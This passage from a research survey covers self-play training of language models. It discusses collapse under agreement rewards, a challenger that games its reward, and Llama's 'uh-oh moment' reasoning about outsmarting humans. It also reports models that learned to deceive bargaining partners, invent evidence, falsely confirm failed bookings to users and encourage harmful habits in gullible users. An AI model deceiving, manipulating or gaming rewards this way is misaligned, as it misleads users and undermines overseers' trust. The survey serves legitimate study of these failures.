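These experiments used small networks, mostly on one narrow task, so their figures don't predict how fast a chat model with billions of parameters would drift. Evidence about larger models from 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from problems that researchers noticed while studying something else, such as the mixed languages in OMAR. He and colleagues counted near-verbatim copies of earlier speeches in their Werewolf games, but this measures repetition, not whether words still mean what they did before training.

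The inverted proposals in Liao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 are the clearest sign that a model with strong pretraining can still develop private conventions. The model's vocabulary also shrank in one version of that game. But most of its gains in the mixed and cooperative games carried over to games with people, which would have been impossible if its English had drifted as far as that of Lee and colleagues' translator.

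Measuring drift in a larger model would require something like the human references in the translation game or the human listeners in the picture game. A fluency score would be much easier to obtain, but it would not detect that a model uses "Deal" to mean "here is my next offer".

### Conversations that go in circles

Self-conversation can also go wrong while every sentence remains good English. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) describes a model trained on film and television subtitles. When two copies of it talked to each other, they often got stuck repeating themselves. In one conversation they kept saying "See you later", and in another they took turns saying that they didn't know what the other was talking about.

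Dull replies are common in such models because they fit almost any message. Loops occur because the model sees only the previous two turns. If it always picks the most probable reply, the same two turns always lead to the same third turn, so the conversation repeats once a pair of turns recurs. Random sampling can break the loop, but a very probable reply can still keep it going for a long time.

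Li and colleagues had two copies talk for up to five turns and rewarded each turn with a weighted sum of three scores:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

- **Ease of answering (r₁)** is high when the turn is unlikely to get one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea".
- **New information (r₂)** is the negative logarithm of the similarity between a speaker's turn and the same speaker's previous turn. A similarity of 0.9 earns about 0.11, and a similarity of 0.3 earns about 1.2.
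- **Coherence (r₃)** is high when the reply is probable given the previous turns, and the previous turn is also probable given the reply. The second condition counts against "I don't know", which gives little hint of what came before it.

Conversations between copies of the trained model lasted 4.48 turns on average before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 3.40 for the model it started from, which had already learned to favour replies specific to the message. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test for dullness used a list of eight set phrases, much like the reward. Human judges provide stronger evidence, preferring the trained model's conversations in 72% of comparisons and the starting model's in 12%. For single replies, the difference was small, at 40% to 36%.

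The judges read conversations between copies of the model but did not talk to it themselves. The model often ended its turns with a question, which made replying easier, but a person might tire of the questions.

The new reward also didn't prevent longer loops. In one example, a copy asked the other's name and then its age, and was told "Daniel" and "Twelve". The second copy then asked the same questions and got the same answers, and the exchange started again. Neither copy repeated its own previous turn, so the penalty on similar turns didn't apply. Comparing each turn with everything the speaker had said would catch this loop, but a stronger penalty on repetition encourages abrupt changes of subject, which the researchers also saw.

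### When Claude talks to Claude

Modern chat models can remember far more than two turns, but their conversations with themselves can still converge. In May 2025, Anthropic described conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, a report on its testing. The conversations moved towards profuse gratitude and then towards abstract, joyful spiritual language, according to a passage quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025). This happened in both open-ended and structured settings, and Anthropic called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points.

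The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* includes a transcript of an extreme case. Copies of the model exchange folded-hands emojis and greetings of "Namaste", then messages that contain little more than a stage direction for silence. The post gives an informal figure of about 100% for the share of open-ended conversations that end this way.

In some conversations, the copies discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length but ended the exchange naturally before reaching the spiritual stage, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*. That stage may therefore depend partly on whether the conversation continues after the copies have run out of things to discuss.

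*Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish of Anthropic, describes the pattern as a kind of feedback loop, which fits how the conversations develop. An assistant that answers warmth with slightly more warmth causes no trouble when a person soon asks about something else, but a copy of the assistant has the same habit, so the warmth builds up. A tendency too small to notice in one reply can then dominate a long conversation. To take invented numbers, if 5% of the sentences in one turn express thanks and each reply raises that share by a tenth of its current value, the share reaches about 87% after 30 replies.

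Anthropic also saw the pattern in other Claude models and wrote that it "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors". IFLScience reports later research describing the same tendency when two language models talk without further input. If models from different developers reached different end states, this would suggest that each model's training determines the themes, while the feedback causes the convergence.

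These conversations show where a finished chat model tends to go when it talks to a copy without a task or supervision. They were not self-play training, since the weights did not change and no reward made spiritual language more likely. But self-play would train on conversations like these. A training program that let copies chat for 50 turns could fill much of its data with mutual thanks, and a judge might then reward those messages for being warm and thoughtful. OMAR's limit of five turns per participant and SEAD's concrete sales task make this less likely.

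## Collapse when the model supplies both the tasks and the answers

A person reading a transcript can usually tell when two copies of a model have started using private words or thanking each other endlessly, but a wrong answer that every copy gives is harder to spot. If the model writes its own tasks and also decides which answers are correct, there may be nothing outside the model to reveal the mistake. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with code and mathematics, where a program can check afterwards what the model has learned.

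### Absolute Zero

Much of this work builds on the training loop that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Absolute Zero*. One language model plays both challenger and solver. As challenger, it writes a short Python program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The solver must then work out whichever of the program, input or output is missing. If the program doubles a number, the solver might have to predict what it returns for 4, find an input for which it returns 8, or write the program after seeing that 4 gives 8 and 5 gives 10.

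The interpreter checks every answer. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The challenger's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of several attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that a task the solver never solves earns 0. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns 0.5. Because impossible tasks earn nothing, the challenger has less reason to write the kind of nonsense that was rewarded in Language Self-Play.

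Each task the model writes must pass three checks, which together form a data gate, before the model can train on it. The program has to run without errors, avoid certain packages that could damage the system, and give the same output when the interpreter runs it twice. The last check rejects most programs that depend on chance or on the time of day.

Zhao and colleagues gave the loop a single example, a function that returns its own input. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems people selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. In a separate test on the plain 7-billion-parameter model, training only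 the solver gave an average of 45.4, and training the challenger too gave 46.8, so most of the benefit came from solving self-written tasks rather than from learning to write better ones.

#### The "uh-oh moment"

While planning a puzzle at step 132 of a run, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment". They saw several worrying passages in this model's reasoning and concluded that the method still needs human oversight.

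The instructions explain part of the wording. The challenger is instructed to write a difficult puzzle for a test subject, described as an I.Q. test, and it receives a higher reward when the solver fails more often. Wanting to outsmart whoever attempts the puzzle is an exaggerated version of that assignment. The remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond the prompt, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such text appeared or whether the model behaved badly outside training. The passage is weak evidence of a hostile goal, but it does show that the reasoning can drift in unintended ways even when an interpreter checks the answers, because the check does not cover the reasoning.

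The paper prompted a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* (2025). The user alapmi pointed out that training on feedback normally assumes a fixed environment and lets developers shape the reward, whereas here the task generator is part of the learner. The question was whether existing ways of supervising AI, such as having models debate each other, would still work when the learner widens its own range of tasks, or whether the challenger needs its own constraints.

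One reply suggested that the issue might not matter, because other researchers had obtained similar gains by training a model repeatedly on just one or two problems. If so, an endless supply of tasks would add little, although tasks generated for a particular purpose could still teach important abilities. Another participant cited evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base version can already do in a few hundred attempts, but others disputed this. A more hopeful reply proposed using a similar loop to teach values, by turning what a model has already learned about human preferences into practice tasks and rewards. The reply added that nobody knows where human feedback is needed to keep this process aligned with what people want.

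The most specific worry was that a challenger might learn to pose harmful requests, which count as "hard" because the solver often refuses them, and that training would then make the solver refuse less often. The reward formula allows this. If the solver refuses seven times out of eight and gives a correct answer once, the challenger earns 0.875 and the update reinforces the one answer that complied. Most coding problems are ethically neutral, but models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. No one in the discussion tested whether self-play would wear down refusals in this way.

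Another participant objected to giving an AI so much control over its own training. The reply was that the risk comes from learning from a reward signal instead of from human data, as all current reinforcement learning does, and not from the AI's control. On this view, supervision methods that treat the model as a black box should work about as well as before.

### Rewarding agreement instead of truth

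Absolute Zero relies on an interpreter to produce the right output. Without such a checker, a common substitute is to sample several answers to the same question and reward those that agree. The agreement reward gives k/n to an answer that k of n samples share. R-Zero uses a related rule that gives 1 to the most common answer and 0 to the others.

This works well when the model's mistakes are scattered, because the most common answer is then likely to be right. It fails when many samples make the same mistake. Suppose the right answer is 8, and the model answers 16 times, sometimes with 8 and otherwise with 7:

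| Samples answering 7 | Samples answering 8 | Reward for 7 | Reward for 8 | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 38% |
| 14 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the wrong answer has an advantage of +0.09 and the right one has −0.16, so the update makes the mistake more common. In the last row, all sixteen answers are identical and wrong, but each earns the maximum reward of 1, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training had gone perfectly. The average reward is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the reward can no longer change the model.

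*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares many rewards of this kind, some based on agreement between samples and others on the model's confidence in its own words. It shows that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences, as in the two-answer example of self-reward. Accuracy rose and then fell with every such method. How soon it fell depended on the starting model, mainly on whether its confident answers were right, and not on engineering choices. Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

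### Survive or Collapse: tasks against rewards

Many proposed remedies change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the choice of tasks matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written, and varied three parts of the loop.

The solver received either a reward for matching the interpreter's output or the agreement reward with n = 16. The challenger received 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts, where success meant matching the interpreter's output in some runs and the output supplied by the challenger in others. The data gate was either on, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or off, admitting every proposal the software could parse.

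The researchers repeated the experiment with a controlled twin of the Python task. They designed a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, in which every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its result. The model had never seen this language in pretraining, and its outputs could not be ambiguous. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the twin. The table shows the seven combinations they ran:

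| Challenger's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

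On Python, the model learned with the gate even when neither role's reward used the true output, but without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. Two other tests, on finding inputs and writing code, showed the same pattern.

The gate establishes that a program has a single correct output but doesn't give that output to the solver. This may be enough, because samples that trace the program correctly all reach the same result, while incorrect ones can differ. If the program's output varies between runs, correct reasoning no longer leads to one shared answer and loses this advantage.

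#### Two ways to collapse

With the agreement reward and no gate, the solver's answers converged as in the example with 7 and 8. Pu and colleagues tracked average reward minus true accuracy, which reached about 1 on the Python task within roughly 200 steps. This kind of collapse also occurred on the twin task, so quirks of Python cannot fully explain it.

Solvers rewarded for matching the true output failed in a different way. Without the gate, the challenger wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an internal ordering that changes between runs. For example, a program that turns an unordered set of words into a list may order them differently each time. The solver can reason correctly about such a program and still not match the recorded output, and the challenger gets a high reward when the solver fails. As these programs filled the training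 data, the reward stopped providing useful information.

This result is relevant to the forum argument about control. An accurate reward for answers did not protect the model from a badly chosen set of tasks, so control over the tasks is a separate risk.

On the twin task, the language rules out ambiguous outputs, and solvers checked against the truth stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is redundant there, but their figures only partly support this. When both roles used the truth, accuracy was 0.61 with the gate and 0.50 without it, so the gate may still have helped the model learn. Each score comes from 150 test questions, too few to be sure that a difference of that size is real.

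#### Why a truthful challenger made things worse

Without the gate, solvers trained on agreement collapsed sooner when the challenger's reward used the true output than when it used the output the challenger claimed. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a challenger checked against the true output writes clean, well-structured programs, and the solver's samples agree most easily on these. Since the solver is rewarded only for agreement, it reaches a false consensus faster.

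The faster collapse was observed, but its explanation is less certain. If clean programs alone led to false agreement, the same pair of rewards should also have failed with the gate on, when every training program had a stable output, but that run reached 0.67. The cause must therefore include some interaction between the clean programs and the bad ones that the open gate let in.

#### A leaking gate

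Pu and colleagues also let a random fraction of the rejected tasks through, using the agreement reward and a challenger judged by its own claims. With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely fell, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, but only 0.004 with a 40% leak.

At a 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but an average that mixed this task with other, easier ones was 0.329, slightly above its value before training. The average fell below its starting level only at a 70% leak, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the model was unharmed at 40%.

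In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened it by 5%. The model kept pace with the strictly gated run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is surprising, because the same leak from the start did almost no harm. A late leak may be more harmful, or results may vary a lot from run to run.

Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly by reusing old tasks. By the time it stopped improving, fewer than 1% of the challenger's proposals were entering the training data. Loosening the gate raised this share only after training had broken down, so Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside instead.

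### Is a strict gate enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability. It was sufficient in their experiments, but other work from 2026 suggests that this is not true in general.

The clearest counterexample is *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), which trained Qwen-2.5 models on a fixed set of competitive-programming problems and used an automatic grader to check each solution. The model wrote none of the tasks and got no reward for agreement. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Scores also rose and fell in shorter runs with several random seeds. Lin interprets this to mean that training first strengthens useful habits from pretraining, then narrows the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

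Lin used REINFORCE, a basic form of policy-gradient training. Pu and colleagues used GRPO with a small KL penalty, which may be one reason their gated runs lasted up to 700 steps. But changing the algorithm helped only partly in Lin's tests. After ten consecutive training runs of 20 steps each, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of problems with REINFORCE and 20.7% with GRPO. Stopping each REINFORCE run near its peak raised REINFORCE's result to 22.2%. GRPO with early stopping averaged only 17.0%, because one of the three chains of consecutive runs collapsed in its final run.

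The results of He, Zuo and colleagues also conflict with the claim. Their problems had checkable answers, so they lacked the ambiguity that Pu and colleagues' gate removes, yet training on agreement still led to collapse. Pu and colleagues reply that the starting model determines which false consensus the solver moves towards, and the gate determines whether it gets there. Alternatively, Pu and colleagues' gated runs may have benefited from a stream of new tasks, or ended before they would have collapsed.

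#### A challenger that games its own reward

A gate can also admit tasks that are valid but useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. A challenger wrote a simpler, related statement for each one the solver had not yet proved. As in Absolute Zero, the challenger received a higher reward for statements that the solver could prove only occasionally.

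Over a long run, the challenger learned to write convoluted statements. More than 80% of them ended in a claim of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver had more problems of suitable difficulty to practise on, but this practice did not help it prove more of the original statements. This happened even though Lean guarantees that statements are well formed and that only valid proofs earn a reward.

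To address this, the researchers added a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the model. The Guide rates how relevant each new statement is to its target and how cleanly it is written, and the program multiplies the challenger's reward by this rating. People still shaped the Guide's standard, because the researchers read generated problems during a long test run and revised its instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

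With the Guide, the challenger's statements stayed similar to the originals, but the solver benefited only modestly. Curves fitted to the results predict that it would eventually prove 67.1% of the original statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Even without the Guide, the solver did better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The tasks got worse, but the solver's accuracy kept improving, though more slowly, so this failure was milder than the one Pu and colleagues saw on Python.

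Freezing the challenger also prevented it from gaming its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the challenger wrote and ended up worse than it did with the unguided, trained challenger. In another test, a different training algorithm made the solver's attempts at each problem nearly identical. The solver then proved each statement either every time or never. The challenger earns nothing in either case, so it stopped learning. Identical answers also ended the learning signal in the agreement example, but for the solver rather than the challenger.

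#### Running out of new information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, argue that self-training declines once the model's own data no longer contain anything new to learn. To measure this, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round and test how well it predicts those of the next:

C = (average prediction error on the new round) − (average prediction error on the old round)

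If the errors are 2.1 and 1.8, the gain C is 0.3. If the small model fitted the old round perfectly, C would equal the KL divergence of the new round's data from the old round's, plus the change in entropy (a measure of how varied the data are). C is zero when the two rounds have the same distribution.

In a 15-round run of R-Zero, C reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. Wang, Li and colleagues propose stopping training when C stays below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds, which would have ended this run near its peak. They also give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers within each round. They suggest the later decline happens because the model keeps training on its own most confident outputs. This explanation agrees with the sharpening account of He, Zuo and colleagues. C also fits the stagnation in Pu and colleagues'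 gated runs, where the challenger had almost nothing new to contribute.

New data are not always useful, however. A page of random characters is very hard to predict and would score highly on C, which is why Cowsik and colleagues rejected unpredictability as a reward for their generator. The increasingly strange theorems in Bailey and colleagues' experiment could also count as new information while teaching the solver little. A low C is therefore a better reason to stop than a high C is to continue.

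The position paper *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar plateau but suggests a different cause, the accumulation of errors in the models' own labels. In its small experiment, two mathematics models trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third iteration, the smaller model's average had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations brought little improvement or made the models worse. A lack of new information could produce the same curve, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

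#### What exploration can and cannot do

If collapse means that every sample gives the same answer, an obvious remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong such a reward has to be. In one version of their model, a term of strength c pushes all possible answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, the policy almost always collapses onto one leading answer if c is below 0.1 and always stays spread out if c is above about 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on how dominant the leading answer is at the start, so preventing a collapse early takes a smaller c than reversing one later.

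The paper also studies a bonus for rare answers. Suppose 15 of 16 samples agree and earn 1 each, while the other earns 0. If the bonus is −c · ln(share), where share is the fraction of samples giving that answer, the rare answer's bonus is c · ln 15 larger than the majority's. Its total reward is therefore higher when c is above 1/ln 15, or about 0.37, which matches the threshold in the paper. A bonus added after GRPO divides by the standard deviation has to be two to three times as strong. This may help explain why settings that work in one training program fail in another.

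Variety alone doesn't make the model more accurate. Hwang and Hwang prove that a term which treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, so if the majority answer is wrong, it stays the majority answer. On 500 mathematics problems, the bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right but lowered the chance that a single answer was right. Exploration keeps the correct answer available, but something else, such as an interpreter or a person, still has to identify it.

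### What could serve as a gate for conversation?

None of these experiments trained a model to hold open-ended conversations, so any lessons for dialog are inferences. Yu, Mou and colleagues surveyed self-play studies and found them concentrated in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can verify answers. They point out that open-ended dialog has no explicit right answer.

The interpreter in these loops checks whether a task has a definite answer, and it can also produce that answer. Pu and colleagues' results suggest that the check alone can be enough to keep training stable, at least for a while. Even that check is hard to define for conversation. Comparing two replies does not show whether a request is sound, because different replies to someone who asks how to apologise to a sister may both be good, and copies of a model can agree because they share the same misunderstanding.

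In some kinds of conversation, a program can partly check the task, for example by confirming that a word game has a valid target word or that a customer's order exists in a database. Messages written by real people are more likely to be requests that someone wants answered, and they can add variety. When Yu, Mou and colleagues had models write queries without examples, the most varied set had a diversity score of 12.0, roughly the number of distinct kinds of query in it. Drawing on a collection of existing instructions raised the score to 29.1.

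For other conversations, the most likely substitute is a model that judges whether a request makes sense. Language Self-Play uses a similar quality rating, but only to adjust the reward, so poor queries still enter training. Bailey and colleagues are optimistic about imperfect checkers, noting that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't verify every solution. The leak experiment seems to support this view, since accuracy held up when the gate let through a fifth of the bad tasks.

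That comparison is probably too favourable to judges. In the leak experiment, bad tasks got through at random, so the challenger could not learn which kinds would pass. A judge tends to repeat the same mistakes. Yu, Mou and colleagues tested models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. Written criteria helped every model, but the best one still chose wrongly in about one case in six. A challenger whose reward rises when the solver struggles would be rewarded for finding such weaknesses, and a judge that wrongly admits 5% of bad requests at the start of training could admit far more by the end.

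## Deception and manipulation learned from self-play

When a challenger learns which bad requests a judge will accept, it exploits the judge's mistakes. The other speaker in a conversation also makes mistakes, and a model can sometimes raise its reward by causing them.

Deception here means creating a false impression because doing so raises the reward. This definition doesn't require an intention, which nobody can observe directly in a language model. A true sentence can deceive, as when a seller mentions the one customer who paid $1.95 but not the many who paid $1.50.

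A model that gives the wrong value for its own hats because it fails to retain the figure has made an error. The same statement becomes deception if training makes it more common because it wins the model more hats. Bluffing in poker or Werewolf is a separate case because all the players have accepted rules that allow it. The concern is that a model will also bluff people who haven't agreed to such a game.

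### When a false claim pays

Suppose a market trader can sell a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $1.00, and a buyer can buy the same rice elsewhere for $2.00. Any price in between benefits both. The buyer asks for the trader's lowest acceptable price and offers to pay the midpoint between the answer and $2.00. One buyer in five walks away if the answer sounds too high.

| Trader's claimed minimum | Price | Trader's gain if sold | Chance of a sale | Expected gain |
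|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (true) | $1.50 | $0.50 | 100% | $0.50 |
| $1.60 (false) | $1.80 | $0.80 | 80% | $0.64 |

A learning algorithm that optimizes only the trader's gain will make the false claim more common. If a quarter of buyers ask to see the wholesale invoice and leave when the claim is false, the expected gain from lying falls to 0.75 × $0.64 = $0.48, so honesty is slightly more profitable.

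Repeated dealings have a similar effect. A trader who lies earns $0.64 in total if the buyer later learns the true figure and never returns. An honest trader with a 30% chance of one more sale expects $0.50 + 0.3 × $0.50 = $0.65. But the second sale affects training only if the reward includes it, and in most of the experiments described so far, the reward covers only one conversation.

### A buyer and a seller with the same weights

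In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained language models on this kind of bargain. In each round, the buyer and the seller both send a message and an offer. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they continue, and both get nothing if the rounds run out. GPT-5.2, which knew both sides' true limits, rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (helping the other side even at one's own expense).

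Five models without special training already scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs. Most of their messages were misleading rather than plainly false. Misleading the other side helped them little, because the better-informed side got less than half of the available gain on average with all five models. It made less aggressive opening offers, while the uninformed side opened so aggressively that it came out ahead even after making concessions.

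In the self-play experiment, one copy of Qwen3-8B played the buyer and another played the seller, and both shared the same trained weights. Each side's reward was its own profit. The next table shows how ratings changed when neither side knew the other's limit. CISPO is a training algorithm related to GRPO.

| Change in rating (0–4 scale) | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's honesty | −0.24 | −0.43 |
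| Buyer's honesty | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Buyer's credulity | +0.15 | +0.16 |

This is self-play in the strict sense, and the reward had no term for deception. It is surprising that buyers became more credulous, since a buyer that trains against a less honest seller has reason to become more suspicious. The copies also closed fewer deals than before, which in some settings lost up to 14% of the available gain.

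The fall in honesty may partly reflect harder bargaining. In one published example, the trained model's messages are nearly the same bland pleasantries as the untrained model's, but its offers go past the other side's limit. A judge might count asking for $2.50 against honesty, even though it is not a false statement about one's minimum.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested the effect of messages apart from offers. They trained buyers and sellers separately against a fixed partner, then removed the messages. The trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the available gain to 1%, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

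The researchers checked the judge against human ratings in only 20 bargains, all rated by a member of their team. A second model judge ranked the experiments in almost the same order, which is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

### Invented evidence in Among Us

Negotiators have a reason to mislead each other. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports false statements even from players who wanted their teammates to reach the right answer. The models played a simplified version of the video game Among Us, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect.

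The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and no recordings of human games. A reward for winning taught the model little about discussion, because a player can vote correctly and still lose. They therefore added two training signals:

- **Listening.** Between messages, the program asks each crewmate who the imposter is, and training raises the probability of the right name.
- **Speaking.** A crewmate's message earns the resulting change in the living crewmates' total belief in the real imposter's guilt.

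Suppose one player is the imposter, and three crewmates put the probability of this at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. One of them reports seeing that player leave the room containing the body, and the probabilities rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The total rises from 0.8 to 1.5, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.7. The speaker would receive the same reward for this message without having seen the player leave. An imposter's reward has the opposite sign, so it directly rewards misleading the crew.

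Crewmates trained with both signals won about twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They accused suspects by name and cited evidence, which they often made up. Imposters learned to accuse someone else in the crewmates' style, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them.

The imposters' lies are bluffs that the game permits, but the crewmates' false evidence is harder to classify. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether such statements come from a small model's poor memory or would persist in larger models, and they do not report how often crewmates lied. In either case, the speaking reward would reinforce false evidence that is convincing.

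This was self-play in a broad sense, because the crewmates and imposters started from the same model but trained as separate policies against earlier versions of each other. One crewmate stayed frozen because, when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes converged on staying silent and voting out whoever spoke. This strategy won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but it would fail against an imposter that had learned it too.

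### Training against simulated people

Two other studies often come up in discussions of self-play, although their models trained against simulated people. The older, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It is a borderline case of self-play because a frozen copy of the same model played the user in most tasks, but the user never learned.

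In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. After the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

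In another task, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful habits. Only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging the habits, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice. An average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

No real users took part, and the researchers designed the tasks to reward bad behaviour. A year later, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a more ordinary incentive, competition for an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning pitch. In a second version, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election messages and social media posts. The same model wrote both competing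 texts, but it never held a conversation with itself and the audience was fixed, so this was not conversational self-play.

The instructions told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked new texts for false claims:

| Share of texts with false or misleading claims | Before training | After imitating winners | After also predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen3-8B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
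| Sales pitches, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election messages, Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election messages, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen3-8B | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentions silicone. But the "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" in the abstract is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The abstract's figure of 188.6% more disinformation is Qwen's result on social media, where Llama's rate fell.

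El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of by biography. Misleading sales claims rose again, by an average of 18% relative to their starting rate, but false election claims did not change on average. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often after training, so their extra false claims may have been errors rather than deception. Its social media posts won noticeably more often as their false claims increased, which fits the definition of deception better.

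People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. They chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy and were not asked to check whether it was true.

### What favours honesty

Self-play has also made messages more accurate. In Deal or No Deal, Liao and colleagues found that the share of faulty messages fell from 27% to 6% even when each player was rewarded only for its own points.

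Their measure combines three faults: false statements about a player's own values, impossible proposals, and proposals that contradict an agreement. Only false statements about values are likely to be useful lies, so much of the fall could come from fewer mistakes rather than less lying. Still, if at most 6% of messages had any of these faults after training, lies about values cannot have become common unless GPT-4 missed many of them.

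Players in the rice bargain also get nothing without a deal, so the threat of failure doesn't explain why honesty fell there. A more likely reason is that players in Deal or No Deal divide several kinds of object. If a book is worth 8 points to one player and 2 to the other, and a hat the reverse, honest statements can lead to a division that gives each of them 8. The rice bargain settles only a price, so every extra cent for the seller comes from the buyer. The starting models also differed, since GPT-3.5 could raise its score a great deal just by making fewer errors.

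An agent can still benefit from lying about its preferences when a negotiation involves several objects. The agents trained by Lewis and colleagues claimed to value items that were worthless to them so that they could concede those items later.

Shared interests don't prevent deception if the reward depends only on what others believe, as the Among Us crewmates show. Checking helps more, but it can also shift deception to statements that aren't checked. In the hidden-role games of He and colleagues, players came to prefer accusations that the game record couldn't disprove. Similarly, with Williams and colleagues' filter, discouraging remarks replaced false booking confirmations.

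Warning the other players can also reduce deception. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one player has information that the others lack. Informed players deceived the others 73% of the time on average, with rates from 6% to 100% across current models. When the others knew that one player was informed, but not which one, deception fell in six of eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

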